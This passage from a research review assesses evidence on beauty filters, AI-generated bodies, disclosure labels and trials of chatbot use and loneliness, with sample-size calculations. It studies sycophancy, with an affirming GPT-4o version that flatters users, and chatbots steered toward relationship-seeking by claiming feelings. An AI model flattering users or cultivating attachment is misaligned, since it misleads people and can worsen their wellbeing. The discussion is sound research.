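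If low self-esteem leads women both to edit their selfies and to dislike their looks, adjusting for self-esteem removed a false link. But if editing lowers self-esteem, which then lowers satisfaction, the adjustment removed part of the real effect. The numbers are the same in both cases. Bugeja and colleagues suggest that high self-esteem may protect women from the effects of editing. To support that, they would need to show that the link between editing and dissatisfaction is weaker among women with high self-esteem, and they didn't report a test of this.

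The satisfaction scores look wrong. Seven items rated from 1 to 5 give totals between 7 and 35, but the paper reports an average of 29.9 and a standard deviation of 10.3, which is possible only if nearly every woman scored at one extreme or the other. After the adjustment, frequent editors were still more afraid of negative judgements of their appearance and more accepting of cosmetic surgery.

Survey findings on body image conflict. Mancin, Cerea and colleagues (2023), in *Instagram use and negative and positive body image*, found that female students who often used Instagram filters compared their appearance with others' more than non-users did, but the two groups didn't differ on body image.

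The survey of Mexican children, *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, found a correlation of −0.42 between exposure to generative AI and satisfaction. It is the study most directly about AI-made pictures of oneself, but it has serious problems beyond the uncertain direction of cause. The researchers did not measure family income, body mass index, puberty or total screen time, any of which could affect both exposure and satisfaction. There was no unexposed group, since every child used such apps at least weekly and the "low" group spent 1 to 1.5 hours a day on them. The questionnaires also overlap, because the one on exposure includes questions about how much children identify with their generated image, and the one on self-image includes questions about identification with digital versions of oneself. The results are also inconsistent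 with each other. The averages for the three groups imply that exposure accounts for about 17% of the variation in satisfaction, while the paper reports 9%.

*Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 339 young Chinese women twice, six months apart. Women who were more anxious about their appearance at the start later used beauty filters more, searched more for beauty advice and sought more feedback on their looks (β = 0.28 to 0.39). The three behaviours also predicted later anxiety, at least as strongly (0.38 to 0.50). This comes closest to evidence that an effect lasts, and it fits a cycle in which anxious women use filters and become more anxious. But a stable trait, such as a general tendency to worry, could also drive both. The coefficients are much larger in size than the correlation of −0.08 between social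 media use and later body image in de Valle's review. Filter use is a much more specific measure than time online, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

None of these studies can show that filters cause eating disorders or body dysmorphic disorder, that a filter harmed a particular person, or that filters explain a trend. In the San Diego survey, 18% of students scored above a clinical cutoff for probable body dysmorphic or eating disorders, but a survey can't show how many would have done so without TikTok.

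### The experiment that is missing

No preregistered experiment on people's own filtered faces seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), in which 570 participants saw other people's faces. Soman and colleagues mention a newer experiment by Dietel and Vocks that included both participants' own faces and other people's, but it also concerned momentary effects.

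A useful trial would last for weeks and recruit people who already filter their selfies, since asking them to stop is easier to justify than asking others to start. Researchers would randomly assign some to carry on as usual and others to take as many selfies with the plain camera. Matching the number matters because looking at one's own face may lower ratings even without a filter. A third group could use only playful filters, which would test the review's main conclusion directly.

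The main outcome should be a trait measure, such as the Body Shape Questionnaire, which participants would fill in at the start, after six weeks and a few months later. Participants would know which group they were in, so the researchers could borrow a method from the large Facebook and Instagram trial and give everyone a short period without filters. The researchers would also need phone logs, since someone who gives up one app can edit a selfie in another.

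Such a trial needn't be enormous, because a score at the start predicts much of the score at the end. The earlier figure of about 700 people per group for detecting an effect of 0.15 assumes that researchers compare only the final scores. If the first and last scores correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces this to

700 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 250 people per group

If filters made no difference, a trial with about 275 people per group would also have an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.15 in either direction. To detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook, 0.06, the trial would need nearly 1,600 per group.

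## Generated images of other people, and the labels that disclose them

Unlike a beauty filter, which alters a user's face, an image generator can produce, from only a line of text, a person who doesn't exist. Researchers have begun to measure what these people look like.

### What generators produce

Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of male and female bodies, including athletes, and coded 300 of the results. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*, the athletes were far more likely than the others to have very low body fat and sharply defined muscles. The women tended to be young, blond and in revealing clothes such as swimwear, while the men were more often shirtless and hyper-muscular. Most of the people were white, and none had a visible disability. When the researchers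 asked for an athlete without specifying a sex, 90% of the pictures showed a man.

In 2024, The Washington Post asked the same three generators for pictures of a "beautiful woman". Every picture showed a thin woman, and 9% showed a woman with dark skin, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Models and Body Image* (2026).

Counts like these are good evidence of what a generator produces for a given prompt. If the 300 Toronto pictures were independent draws, finding no visible disability in any of them would put the true share below about 1% for those prompts. But what people see in their feeds also depends on what creators ask for, which results they post and what the platform promotes. Someone who generates 50 images of women and posts the thinnest makes the feed more extreme than the generator's typical output, and an advertiser who asks for a range of bodies makes it less extreme.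 The counts also need a benchmark, because if the women in fashion advertising are just as thin, generators are copying the thin ideal without making it narrower.

*Misrepresentation of semaglutide in social media* gets closer to real exposure because it examines weight-loss content that people had posted on Instagram and TikTok. It reports an average probability of over 50% that AI had modified the before-and-after pictures. An average probability is weaker evidence than a count of altered pictures, since it could mean that half the pictures were certainly altered or that all of them looked somewhat doubtful.

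No viewers took part in the Toronto study, so it can't show an effect on anyone. The university's article acknowledges this and calls for more research on self-esteem and body image. The researchers were less careful in an article on PsyPost, where they wrote of "the lowered body image satisfaction that ensues" from idealised generated bodies.

### Telling women that AI made the pictures

In the experiment *Filtering Trust*, women viewed ten AI-generated influencers. The women's body ratings fell, and on both questionnaires the fall did not differ significantly between those who had been told the influencers were AI-generated and those who had not (p = 0.117 and p = 0.693).

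The experiment had no neutral control group and no group that saw ordinary pictures. Ten photographs of human influencers might have lowered the ratings just as much.

The comparison between the groups was randomised, but it is imprecise. If the 296 women were split evenly, the two p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.18 and 0.05 standard deviations in how much ratings changed, each with a margin of error of about 0.23. The thin pictures in the experiment by Price and colleagues had an effect of a little over 0.5 on the same measure. If the generated influencers had an effect of 0.5 and the information halved it, an experiment of this size would miss that difference about four times in ten. Only an equivalence test could show that the information made too little difference to matter.

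Trust in technology fell more among the women who knew about the AI (p = 0.010), so the null result on body image is probably not due to participants ignoring what they were told. The other women's assumptions are harder to guess. If many of them suspected that the influencers were artificial, the two groups' beliefs differed less than the researchers intended.

Axios reported that labeling such posts "essentially doesn't matter" for body satisfaction. The researchers had already overstated their result by concluding that AI-generated influencers harm body image "regardless of whether the role of AI is known". A fairer summary would be that telling women about the AI made no detectable difference.

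In August 2026, the Saudi newspaper Okaz described an experiment in which women aged 18 to 31 saw either very thin, toned AI-generated women exercising or AI-generated women of various sizes cooking and painting. A warning explained that the people were not real. Satisfaction reportedly dropped "within seconds" in the first group and rose in the second, which the newspaper attributed to the subconscious mind falling into a trap. It named neither the researchers nor the journal and gave no numbers. Even if the account is accurate, the groups saw different activities as well as different bodies, and cooking may draw less attention to a woman's figure than exercise does. To show that the warning failed, the researchers would also have needed a group that saw the same images without it, and Okaz mentions none.

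### Labels before and after generative AI

The European Union, California and China have begun to require labels on some AI-generated content, according to *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*. Researchers had already spent years testing similar labels on retouched photographs.

Medical Xpress (2016) reported two studies in which David Frederick and colleagues recruited a total of 2,288 women. Some saw advertisements with slender models, while others saw the same advertisements with a red label, "WARNING, this photo has been photoshopped", or in a "subvertised" version, altered to undercut the original message. Neither change left women more satisfied with their bodies than the original advertisements did. If roughly equal numbers of women saw each version across the two studies, the margin of error is only about 0.10 standard deviations. This null result is therefore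 much more informative than the one from *Filtering Trust*, and it is strong evidence against a large benefit from that kind of warning.

Some wordings may do harm. In York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*, a researcher named McComb describes the effects of four kinds:

- a generic notice that someone has altered the image
- a specific one that names the altered body part
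- a warning that the photo can be bad for body image or health
- a statement that the model is underweight

The specific notices and the warnings made women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies feel worse. Women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning label. A label that names the model's thighs could easily draw a viewer's attention to her own. These are subgroup findings, though, which are usually less reliable than results for everyone.

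A 2022 review also concluded that simple disclaimers do not reliably protect body satisfaction, according to *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026). *Illegally beautiful* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study of 480 people, tested more detailed notices on influencers' sponsored posts. They ranged from a vague statement that the photo had been retouched to a description of exactly how. The notices lowered trust, which made people think more about how advertisers try to persuade them, and people who did so compared their bodies less with the influencer's. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one in the slimming-filter experiment, because people who distrust influencers may compare themselves less anyway.

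Comments from other users may help a little. PsyPost describes an experiment in which women saw idealised Instagram pictures with different kinds of comments. Dissatisfaction rose in every group, but less among those who read "reality check" comments about how unrealistic such pictures are. The comments did not change how much the women compared themselves with the people in the pictures. So if the benefit is real, it did not come from reduced comparison, the mechanism proposed in *Illegally beautiful*.

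Showing the original picture next to the altered one seems more promising. Dolan describes an experiment in which young women who saw an enhanced photo with the unaltered version and a disclaimer were less accepting of thin ideals and of cosmetic surgery for social reasons. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* tested a similar comparison, but appreciation also rose after ordinary idealised posts. This approach can't be used for wholly generated people, because there is no unaltered original.

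Labels do change what people think of an image's producer. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research on brands that use AI models to promote body positivity. Labelling the models "AI-generated" was not enough to repair people's opinion of the brand. Adding a sentence explaining that the system was trained only on licensed photos of real people with diverse bodies raised opinions to the level of brands that used no AI. The researchers did not measure how viewers felt about their own bodies. Together with the fall in trust reported in *Filtering Trust*, this suggests that a label can easily change a viewer's opinion of the sender without much changing her view of herself.

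Brooke Bennett's explanation for that is that women expect other people to be fooled even when they themselves are not. If that is right, a label that a participant knows everybody sees should do more than a notice given only to that participant. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could tell half the participants that every user of the platform sees the label, and the other half that it is part of the study.

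### The same body, photographed and generated

People who never see a generated influencer will still see plenty of human ones, so the harm that generated images add is how much more harm they cause than whatever people would otherwise have seen.

Suppose researchers show participants the same woman's body as a photograph, a retouched photograph and a generated image, with landscapes as the control. Suppose also that, compared with landscapes, the photograph lowers body satisfaction by 0.25 standard deviations, the retouched photograph by 0.30 and the generated image by 0.32. An experiment with only generated images and landscapes would correctly report an effect of 0.32. Ordinary photography would account for 0.25 of that effect, retouching for 0.05 and generation for 0.02, but readers might attribute all of it to AI.

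Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University came closest to this comparison in a preregistered experiment that Dolan reports. They collected 30 Instagram pictures of women confirmed to be AI-generated. Research assistants paired each one with a little-known human influencer who matched on demographic traits, hair and eye colour, pose and visible skin. Eight students rated the pictures for how closely they fitted beauty ideals, how human the influencers looked and how typical they seemed of Instagram, and the researchers kept 20 pairs. The 303 participants, aged 18 to 74, saw pictures of either the AI-generated women, the human women, or houses and rooms. Nobody told them beforehand that any of the influencers were AI-generated.

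Both sets of influencers left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than the houses did, by similar amounts. Neither set changed their satisfaction with their faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery, and women's responses to the two kinds of influencer did not vary with age.

This study is better evidence than *Filtering Trust* that pictures of generated women lower body satisfaction, because it has a control group. Its evidence that generated pictures do no more harm than photographs is weaker. With about 100 women per group, a simple comparison of the human and AI groups has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, nearly as large as the whole effect of thin-ideal pictures. If the researchers also measured body satisfaction beforehand, and those ratings correlated with the later ones at 0.8, the margin shrinks to about 0.17. Even then, pictures of generated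 women could be 50% less harmful than photographs or 50% more harmful.

Dolan also describes two experiments from 2023 with conflicting results. In one, a human influencer raised anxiety about appearance more than a virtual one did. But each group saw only one influencer, and participants knew that the virtual one was computer-generated, so the difference could come from how the pictures were made, what participants knew, or who the two influencers were. The other study, which included an experiment with more than 400 people, found that virtual influencers reduced well-being at least as much as human ones.

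Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, used a better design with far too few people. This master's thesis compared pictures of celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes and AI-generated travel scenes. The AI travel scenes are a useful addition, because they show whether generated pictures affect people's answers even with no body in them. The results were not significant, but 125 women across four conditions is about 31 in each. The comparison of most interest is

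(AI celebrity − AI travel) − (celebrity − travel)

Each of the four averages has its own sampling error, so the standard error of this difference is about √(4/31) = 0.36 standard deviations. The true difference would have to be about one standard deviation for an 80% chance of a significant result. Kaplan adjusted for participants' usual body dissatisfaction and other traits, which helps, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of plausible size. Kaplan also gives the small groups as a possible reason for the null result.

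If a photograph and a generated image show the same body and viewers can't tell them apart, the two pictures must have the same effect. Generating images can therefore add harm only by changing which bodies people see, what they believe about those bodies, or how many such pictures they see and which ones. A closely matched experiment without labels holds the first two constant and leaves out the third, so it can't measure the harm from any of them.

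Generated images of women may be more idealised than photographs. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* found that Czech participants who were sexually attracted to women rated AI-generated nudes as more attractive than photographs of real women, though the researchers acknowledge that the pictures also differed in details such as hairstyle, pose and shoes. If the typical generated woman is more idealised than the typical photographed one, a study that carefully matches the two kinds of image removes the difference that might do extra harm. Researchers would need to test separately whether images of the same body have different effects when generated rather than photographed, and whether the generated images people typically see in their feeds have different effects from the photographs they see there.

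The content of a picture also matters when the influencer is generated. Lin and Bi (2026), in *Designed to Inspire or to Compare*, showed 174 American women posts that varied a virtual influencer's body shape and visible wealth, and found that the two together influenced how far the women adopted the ideal. Generation makes such experiments easier because researchers can change a body and leave the rest of the picture alone.

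The fashion industry has even begun to produce material for the same-body comparison. According to SmarterArticles, H&M announced in 2025 that it would make AI "digital twins" of 30 real models. A full experiment could randomly assign women to five sets of pictures:

- photographs of real models
- the same photographs, retouched
- generated images of the same models with the same bodies
- women that a generator produces from a plain prompt
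- landscapes

Researchers could also tell half the women in each of the first four groups that the pictures were AI-generated, whether or not they were. This would separate the effect of how a picture was made from the effect of how viewers think it was made. The first of the 2023 experiments mixed the two. Researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, as they already do with cover stories.

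A study would need about 1,700 women per group to show that generation adds less than 0.1 standard deviations, or about 620 per group if earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8. At 620 per group, the five groups would need roughly 3,100 women, which is more than ten times the Pepperdine sample but feasible online.

### Volume, cost and tailoring

Even that experiment would hold constant the volume and visual quality of AI influencer accounts, which may matter most in everyday life. Katy Bruchmann, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, told Axios that companies can hire an AI influencer cheaply and have it sell a drink in Brazil tonight and a T-shirt in Tokyo tomorrow. According to *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, lower costs have increased both the volume and the visual quality of such accounts. Findings about earlier, more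 obviously artificial characters may therefore not apply to newer ones.

More generated pictures don't necessarily mean more exposure to thin ideals. Suppose a woman sees 200 pictures a day, 40 of them of idealised bodies, and generated influencers with idealised bodies then replace 20 of the 200. She still sees 40 if they replace human influencers with similar bodies, but 60 if they replace pets and holiday scenery. Whether 60 is worse than 40 depends on how effects grow with exposure, and in older reviews of thin-ideal research, longer exposure tended to go with smaller effects.

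Bruchmann describes a slower process in which virtual influencers copy thin celebrities, become numerous enough to make thinness look normal, and so shift the standard for real people as well. A laboratory experiment would detect almost none of this, because the women in the control group, who look at landscapes, live in the same culture and would have absorbed the same new standard.

There is little evidence from everyday life. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 600 Pakistani students in which those who saw more AI-generated content had lower self-esteem and body satisfaction. Like the survey of Mexican children, it can't show which came first. SmarterArticles repeats a BBC interview with a student who had recovered from an eating disorder. She had seen girls as young as 12 comment on pictures of very thin generated people,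 asking how to get that body. The comments suggest that some young viewers think generated bodies are attainable, but they don't show how many do or whether any of those girls went on to eat less.

Tailoring is harder still to study. Brands can quickly revise a virtual influencer's looks and messages in response to data on audience reactions, according to *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising*. In the experiments, everyone in a group sees the same pictures, and researchers report the average response. Suppose ten styles of picture lower a particular woman's rating by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, and the effects of the styles vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The style that affects her most would then lower it by about 0.30. A feed that showed her only that style would have twice the average effect,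 even though every picture in it had been in the experiment. But platforms and advertisers select for attention and sales, and the pictures that hold her attention may or may not be the ones that make her feel worst.

To test volume and tailoring together, researchers could hide posts with generated people from a random half of volunteers' feeds for several weeks and measure body image before and afterwards. The main obstacle would be finding those posts. Axios reports that Meta relies on creators to label AI content or on its own systems to detect it, that TikTok encourages creators to label it and sometimes does so itself, and that likely AI content still appears without a label. If the researchers' filter caught only half of the generated posts, the difference between the groups would be about half as large, and the trial would need four times as many people. To detect an effect as large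 as that of leaving Facebook, it would need about 6,300 volunteers per group instead of nearly 1,600.

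## What trials of chatbot use show

Conversations with a chatbot are harder to study than pictures because the chatbot writes each reply in response to what the person has just written. In the Instagram experiment by Price and colleagues, every woman in a group saw the same ten pictures for ten seconds each. When two people are assigned to the same chatbot, one may discuss a divorce and the other a spreadsheet. Researchers can randomise which chatbot people get, its settings and the opening topic, but they can't randomise what participants go on to write. If people whose conversations turned gloomy end the month lonelier, the conversations may have made them lonelier, or their loneliness may have made the conversations gloomy.

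Talking to a chatbot also takes time that people might have spent talking to someone else, so it could leave them lonelier even if every reply were kind and sensible. The main trials measure loneliness, mood and contact with other people, not body image.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

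Neither format nor topic had a significant effect. About 327 people used each format, so a plain comparison of two formats has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.09 if people's first and last scores correlate at 0.8. This is decent evidence that adding a voice does little to the average person's loneliness within a month, but only for light use, since participants averaged just over five minutes a day.

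Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, as did time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that, without a control group, both changes could reflect trends unrelated to the chatbot.

The finding most suggestive of harm is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whichever group they were in. Their format and topic were randomly assigned, but they chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. For example, a man whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, which makes him a heavy user with a bad outcome even if the chatbot did him no harm. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start of the trial doesn't solve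 this, because the break-up came later.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also found an association between very heavy use and signs of emotional dependence outside the trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users. Finding the association in both sets of data makes it more credible, but it could appear in both because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes dependence by randomly assigning people to different amounts of daily use, such as ten minutes or sixty.

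### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano ran a trial with the kind of control group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play online word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covers friendships, family and belonging.

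With about 78 people per group, a simple comparison of the groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations and would miss an effect of 0.3 about half the time. The result is therefore evidence against large effects in either direction, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

The groups did differ in their desire to connect, which after a week averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale for chatbot users and 1.46 for word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the three questions cover only whether someone wants a person to talk to, support or company "right now". Someone who has started chatting to a companion every day might have that companion in mind. Even if participants meant other people, their answers could reflect a healthy push towards friends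 or a need the chatbot had left unmet.

Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships, which the paper calls a possible cause for concern. But these participants mostly described the impact as positive, and their social health scores did not differ accordingly. No one was randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human, so the mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one in the slimming-filter experiment.

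Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a final survey had kept chatting, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. This result weakens the claim that companion apps are unusually habit-forming, at least for people who didn't seek one out.

### Changing the chatbot's manner

Two larger trials varied how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one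 version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People who had the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 in favour of the warmer versions (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out average effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations, which the Replika trial was far too small to rule out.

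Kirk and colleagues also calculated a "number needed to harm" of 23. For every 23 people given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, one more came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder at the end of conversations. "Harm" here means only this pattern in people's ratings, which could be an early sign of dependence and deserves a follow-up.

The researchers also randomly assigned topics. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). A separate group who had talked to the AI only once had about the same emotional health as those who discussed emotional matters, so perhaps political talk helped and emotional talk had no effect. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The paper's figures for the benefit of political talk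 are also inconsistent, since it reports a gain of 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25.

The second trial concerned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. People with the affirming version were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations). The affirming group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, and felt about as well understood by those people.

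Either the affirming version lowered social satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. Comparing both with the no-AI group could have shown which, but the researchers measured social satisfaction weekly and that group answered only the first and last surveys. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome. The neutral version is unusual because ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users, and the researchers had to use a second pass to remove the validating language. The trial is therefore more useful to a company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot than to someone deciding whether to use one.

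### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the design of the Facebook and Instagram trials to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

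Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the trial, that group was 0.16 less lonely than the control group (p = 0.016). It also reported more social support and more in-person contact. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. The p-values imply 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first difference in loneliness and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second. These overlap so much that the effect may not have grown.

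Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, as when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling a relative. About 8% of the 14-day group's written comments mentioned asking people for things the writer would otherwise have asked an AI for, while 42% reported little or no change in the writer's social life.

The control group also gave up AI, but for only one day, which should have made its members less likely to quit or to feel left out. Participants still knew whether they had gone without AI for one day or fourteen, and this may have affected their answers. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did (a gap of 0.43 standard deviations), but the ChatGPT usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so both results could be right. Alternatively,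 people in the 14-day group may have wanted to describe themselves as changed, and the same wish could have lowered their loneliness scores. But if they had been eager to please, they would probably have reported better moods too, and they did not.

The control group also had more dropout. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the last survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the control group, which could earn a bonus of about $6 instead of $80. If loneliness had fallen by 0.2 standard deviations more in the extra 12% who left the control group than in the controls who stayed, losing them would make the control group look lonelier and add about 0.03 to the apparent benefit. That gap would have to be about 0.7 to produce the whole 0.10, which seems unlikely. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, so the 0.16 figure is more vulnerable to this bias.

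Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times what they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the trial more precise than that plan suggests, with a standard error of about 0.045. Even so, if the true effect were 0.05, a trial like this would reach significance about one time in five, and its significant estimates would average 0.11. They preregistered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state but did not adjust for testing both. A simple adjustment would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056. The most likely interpretation is still that giving up AI has a small benefit, perhaps about the size of the 0.06 found for leaving Facebook.

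### Following users for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said that turning to AI could "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". The word "potentially" is warranted because the broader measure did not show this effect.

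*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Using the characters for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 users, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't affect their well-being, and such variables are hard to find.

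Companionship is also hard to define. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Of these, 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who gave companionship as their main reason had lower well-being, while more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. People with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, so some of the gap in well-being probably existed before they started using the app.

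### Compared with what

In contrast to these mixed results, De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports a clear benefit. One of its experiments, described in Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or being alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the chatbot and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. In a week-long experiment, people who talked to a chatbot were less lonely on most days than people who did not. None of the experiments compared the chatbot with a friend or relative.

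As with thin-ideal pictures, the effect depends on the comparison. Tappin argues that to learn what chatbots do to people in general, the right comparison is whatever they would otherwise have been doing. For a whole population,

effect of chatbot use = sum over activities of (share of chatbot time taken from the activity) × (effect of the chatbot compared with that activity)

Suppose half an hour with a chatbot leaves people 0.2 standard deviations less lonely than half an hour of YouTube, but 0.3 lonelier than half an hour with a friend. If 80% of chatbot time replaces YouTube and 20% replaces time with friends, the average effect is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.10, so chatbots reduce loneliness. If the split is even, the effect is +0.05, so they increase it. Even a flawless experiment on either comparison could not show whether chatbots reduce loneliness overall, because that depends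 on these shares, which nobody has measured well.

Other comparisons can mislead too. Tappin discusses a trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, improved symptoms compared with a waiting list. Being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, so the trial could overstate how much Therabot helped. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being chatbot at several universities. Students in both groups became less lonely over the semester, and loneliness fell only slightly more in the chatbot group (β = −0.03). Without a control group, the effect of students settling in would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

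The trials also differ in whom they study. Fang, Guingrich and Kirk gave people a chatbot to use, while Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already relied on it. Stopping need not reverse the effects of starting, since established users may have lost the habit of asking other people for help. In Zhao's trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. Long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

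What people use AI for probably matters as well. Asking a chatbot for company provides something that resembles company, but asking it to fix a spreadsheet doesn't, and may replace a conversation with a colleague.

The length of the trials explains another part of the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking to the warmer versions than after the colder ones. This benefit shrank over the month, and emotional health at the end was no different. De Freitas and colleagues could therefore be right that a chatbot relieves loneliness over a quarter of an hour, even if a month of chatting leaves people about as lonely as before.

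### The model changes before the results arrive

Unlike a magazine photograph, a chatbot may change before a trial of it is published, because the model behind it may be replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-3 in one experiment and GPT-4 in others.

Model replacement can make trial results outdated because newer models talk to people differently. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. If that continued, a trial that took 18 months from choosing its model to publication would describe chatbots about 1.4 points less relationship-seeking than the ones people were then using. The trial could overestimate or underestimate attachment to current chatbots,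 because attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest one. The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Updating a chatbot's model can itself affect users. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, ordinary and heavy users appeared sensitive to changes in the model, such as its voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. The results of a trial that spans an update therefore reflect the old model, the new one and the switch between them.

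The steering experiment suggests that researchers could partly solve this problem by testing a property of chatbots instead of a particular product. If they know how attachment varies with relationship-seeking, they can measure how relationship-seeking a new model is and predict how much attachment it will produce. This assumes that relationship-seeking has the same effect in every model, but the existing data come from only one. Later trials could check the assumption by comparing two models at the same level of relationship-seeking.

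For a result to carry over at all, a trial has to record:

- the exact model version and the dates of use, since "ChatGPT" can refer to several models within a year
- the system prompt (the hidden instructions that set a chatbot's manner), along with settings such as memory, voice and the length of replies
- any updates during the trial, which for a commercial app such as Replika requires the company's help
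- time-stamped logs of the conversations, with participants' consent, and a record of what they would otherwise have been doing

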